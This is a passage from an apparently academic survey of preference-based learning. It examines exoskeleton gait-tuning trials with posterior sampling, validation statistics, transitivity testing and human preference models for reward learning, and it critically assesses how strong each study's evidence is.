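People's inconsistency limits how accurately any model can predict their choices. If people repeat 73.9% of such choices, a model that knew their utilities exactly would predict between 74% of them (if people are certain about some pairs and guess on the others) and 85% (if every pair is equally difficult). The study's model may therefore be close to the limit, but the limit is estimated from 46 repeated choices and is uncertain by more than ten percentage points.

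General-purpose reward models averaged only 58.8%. This matters for the experiments in the previous section that used reward models in place of people, though responses based on personal memories are hard for a general model to score.

Accuracy depends only on which option the model ranks higher, while log-likelihood also depends on how far apart it places them. Baek and colleagues report log-likelihood for comparisons in which participants could prefer either setting or report a tie. After participants had tried five settings in each condition, the average negative log-likelihood was 0.81 for the ankle and 1.01 for the elbow. Assigning equal probability to the three answers would give 1.10, so the predictions for the elbow were only slightly better than guessing.

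Baek and colleagues also compared these early estimates with utilities fitted to all of a participant's data, and found average correlations of 0.72 for the ankle and 0.53 for the elbow. These correlations show how quickly the model approaches its final estimates, but those estimates may still differ from the true utilities. This test can also conflict with the test of predicting new answers. After 20 settings in the elbow study, a model that shared data between conditions predicted new answers better than separate models did, but its estimates correlated less well with the full-data utilities. The full-data utilities came from separate models, which may have biased the correlations in favour of separate models.

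### Posterior sampling with exoskeleton users

Some of the most direct tests of posterior sampling used Atalante, a motorised exoskeleton that moves its wearer's legs. In *Preference-Based Learning for Exoskeleton Gait Optimization*, Tucker, Novoseller and colleagues (2019) adapted Self-Sparring to find each user's preferred step length. Their algorithm, CoSpar, keeps a posterior over the utilities of 15 step lengths between 8 and 18 centimetres and assumes that similar lengths have similar utilities. Before each trial, it draws one set of utilities from the posterior and selects the length with the highest utility in that draw. The user then walks at that step length and compares it with the previous one.

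Users could also ask for longer or shorter steps. CoSpar recorded each request as a preference for the suggested length over the one just tried, even if the user had never walked with the suggested length.

Three able-bodied users completed 20 trials each. They then tried the gaits with the highest, average and lowest estimated utility in random order and ranked them without knowing which was which. All three rankings matched the posterior, which would happen by chance once in 216 times. One user also completed two runs in which the algorithm adjusted two gait features at once, with similar success.

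These rankings test the broad shape of the learned utilities at three points. Tucker and colleagues say that CoSpar concentrates on the best region rather than aiming for accurate utilities everywhere. The earlier analysis of low-regret learners predicts this behaviour.

#### Six gait features

*Human Preference-Based Learning for High-dimensional Optimization of Exoskeleton Walking Gaits* (Tucker, Cheng and colleagues, 2020) extended the method to six gait features, including step length, step width and pelvic tilt. Even ten values per feature would give a million possible gaits, too many for a joint posterior. The paper's algorithm, LineCoSpar, therefore samples utilities only for gaits along a random line through the current favourite and for gaits already in the data.

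Six able-bodied volunteers with no exoskeleton experience tried 30 gaits each, which gave at most 29 comparisons and 30 suggestions per person. The experimenters then began a validation phase without telling the volunteers. Each volunteer made four comparisons between the gait with the highest estimated utility and a random gait. Four volunteers preferred the gait with the highest estimate every time, one preferred it three times, and one preferred it only once.

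The learned gait won 20 of 24 comparisons. If users had chosen at random, the probability of a result at least this good would have been about 1 in 1,300. But a gait can beat most random gaits without being the best. If users made no errors, a gait better than 83% of the alternatives would win 83% of the time, so the learned gaits may have been only in the top fifth. Four comparisons per user are also too few to show much about any individual, since a user who chose at random would prefer the learned gait all four times in 1 of 16 cases.

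Tucker and colleagues also found that users tried more gaits in the regions with higher estimated utility. This is weak evidence that the algorithm recovered the true utilities, because it picks gaits using draws from the same posterior that the estimates come from. Each user gave at most 59 preferences, so most of the estimated utilities depend on the assumption that similar gaits have similar utilities.

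The users' preferences also differed. A simple measure of static balance correctly predicted all of one user's preferences, but only 37.5% to 75% for each of the other five. A single set of utilities fitted to all six users would have hidden these differences.

### Later trials with assistive devices

Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Personalized Lower-limb Exoskeleton Assistance via Preference-based Bayesian Optimization*, optimised six parameters of a hip exoskeleton for five healthy users. Their algorithm chose the settings with the highest sum of estimated utility and an uncertainty bonus, rather than using posterior sampling. Each run used 20 comparisons.

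In validation, users preferred the optimised setting to a random one 90.7% of the time. The paper gives the number of validation comparisons per run as two in one place and five in another. The percentages fit five, which would make the result 136 of 150. Users chose the optimised setting less often when the random one was similar to it, as expected if choices are noisier when the utility gap is smaller.

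Comparing the optimised setting with the starting point can be a harder test than comparing it with random settings. *Shortcomings of human-in-the-loop optimization of an ankle-foot prosthesis emulator* describes one participant whose preferences guided the tuning of a prosthetic ankle, using a different algorithm. At the end, the participant could request the optimised setting, a generic one or the starting one, and liked the starting one best. This is only one case, but a trial that used random alternatives might have missed the problem.

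Some studies try to learn utilities over a wider range of settings. *ROIAL* (2020) chose gaits for the information they would provide while avoiding those that users found unsafe or uncomfortable. It tested three able-bodied users, who also placed each gait in an ordered category. The model usually predicted a gait's category to within one step, but the study did not measure the noise in users' category labels.

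Researchers could independently check the setting an algorithm learns for a person by comparing it with one that person chose themselves. In *User preference-based human-in-the-loop tuning of exoskeleton assistance during walking*, Schäfer, Zhao and colleagues (2026) gave 11 people a remote control to adjust four timings of a hip exoskeleton. The participants took about 11 minutes on average to find a setting they liked.

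Energy use is a poor substitute for this check. Schäfer and colleagues found that moving the timings by up to 8% of a stride did not significantly change the energy used in walking. A preferred setting also need not be the most beneficial one. *Understanding patient preference in prosthetic ankle stiffness* notes that researchers do not know whether users prefer settings that benefit them in the long term.

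### Circular choices

A person with fixed utilities can still give circular answers by chance. The café customer, whose choices follow the linear link, does so in 12% of sets of three answers about coffee, tea and juice. Someone who likes all three equally does so in 25%. To test whether preferences are transitive (anyone who prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C), researchers therefore need to repeat each comparison and check whether the majority choices are circular.

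Passing this test shows only that the options have a consistent order. The café customer's majority choices pass it, but no Bradley-Terry utilities reproduce their choice probabilities.

Most exoskeleton trials cannot test transitivity because users compare each gait only with the one before it. Thirty different gaits give a chain of 29 comparisons, and any set of answers fits some ranking. In the elbow study by Baek and colleagues, participants tried the first setting again at the end, which turned the chain into a loop of 25 comparisons. But the answers would violate transitivity only if all 25 favoured the later setting or all 25 favoured the earlier one.

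Baek and colleagues also asked participants whether each setting was acceptable. If a comparison contradicted these ratings, participants answered again until the conflict disappeared, and the analysis used only their final answers. This removed some of the inconsistency needed to test the choice model.

### Do people choose as the model assumes?

*Models of human preference for learning reward functions* compared two models of how people judge clips of behaviour, one based on summed reward and the other on regret. Knowing whether a clip ended in a better position than it started helped to predict people's choices, which it would not have done if they judged only by summed reward. The regret model described their preferences better.

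This is evidence against the summed-reward model, but it doesn't show that the regret model is correct. As Knox and colleagues formulate them, both models pass their scores through the same logistic curve, so comparing them cannot test the curve.

Researchers can also try to change how people answer. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025) tested three ways of bringing people's answers closer to a chosen preference model. One showed people the reward information they needed to apply the model, another trained them to follow it, and the third changed the wording of the question. Changing the wording increased conformity with either model, but the increase was significant only for certain models in certain settings.

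Showing respondents the reward function is only a proof of concept, because outside an experiment nobody knows it. This lets a study compare learned rewards with known ones, but it tests how people apply the rewards they are given, not whether the method recovers their own values. Training respondents avoids this limitation if it teaches them how to judge a clip and lets them decide what matters.

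The same paper notes that most language model training treats each response as a single decision, and in that setting these preference models differ little. Even then, differences between people, changes over time, and the shape of the link function still matter.

### The size of the utilities

In the exoskeleton trials, a few dozen comparisons were enough to find settings that most users preferred to random ones. The validation trials do not show whether the estimated differences in utility were accurate, because applying any increasing function to the learned utilities would leave the same setting ranked first and produce the same validation results.

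The size of the utility gaps relative to the noise affects the width of the posterior and how much the learner explores. Tucker and colleagues fixed this scale before the 2020 trial. Under their settings, a user comparing two very different gaits with a typical utility gap would pick the better one 94% of the time and would repeat that choice 89% of the time. If real users are noisier than this, the posterior will be too narrow.

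How a study treats ties also affects the estimated gaps. The 2020 trial discarded "no preference" answers, and so lost evidence that two gaits were about equally good. Liu and colleagues recorded a tie as one vote for each setting, which pulls the estimated gap towards zero. Baek and colleagues gave ties their own probability in the likelihood.

When only one feature is adjustable, researchers can measure the noise in people's choices directly. In *Patient-Preferred Prosthetic Ankle-Foot Alignment for Ramps and Level-Ground Walking*, people with prosthetic feet made 35 choices for each of three walking tasks, saying whether they would rather have the foot tilted up or down from its current angle. The study fitted a cumulative normal curve to their answers. The preferred setting was the angle at which the two answers were equally likely, and the slope of the curve measured how reliable the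 choices were.

A user would have to compare the same two gaits about 85 times to distinguish a logistic utility gap of 1.49 from one of 2.2 (choice probabilities of 82% and 90%). In the 2020 trial, users made at most 29 comparisons before validation, in a session with about an hour of exoskeleton testing.
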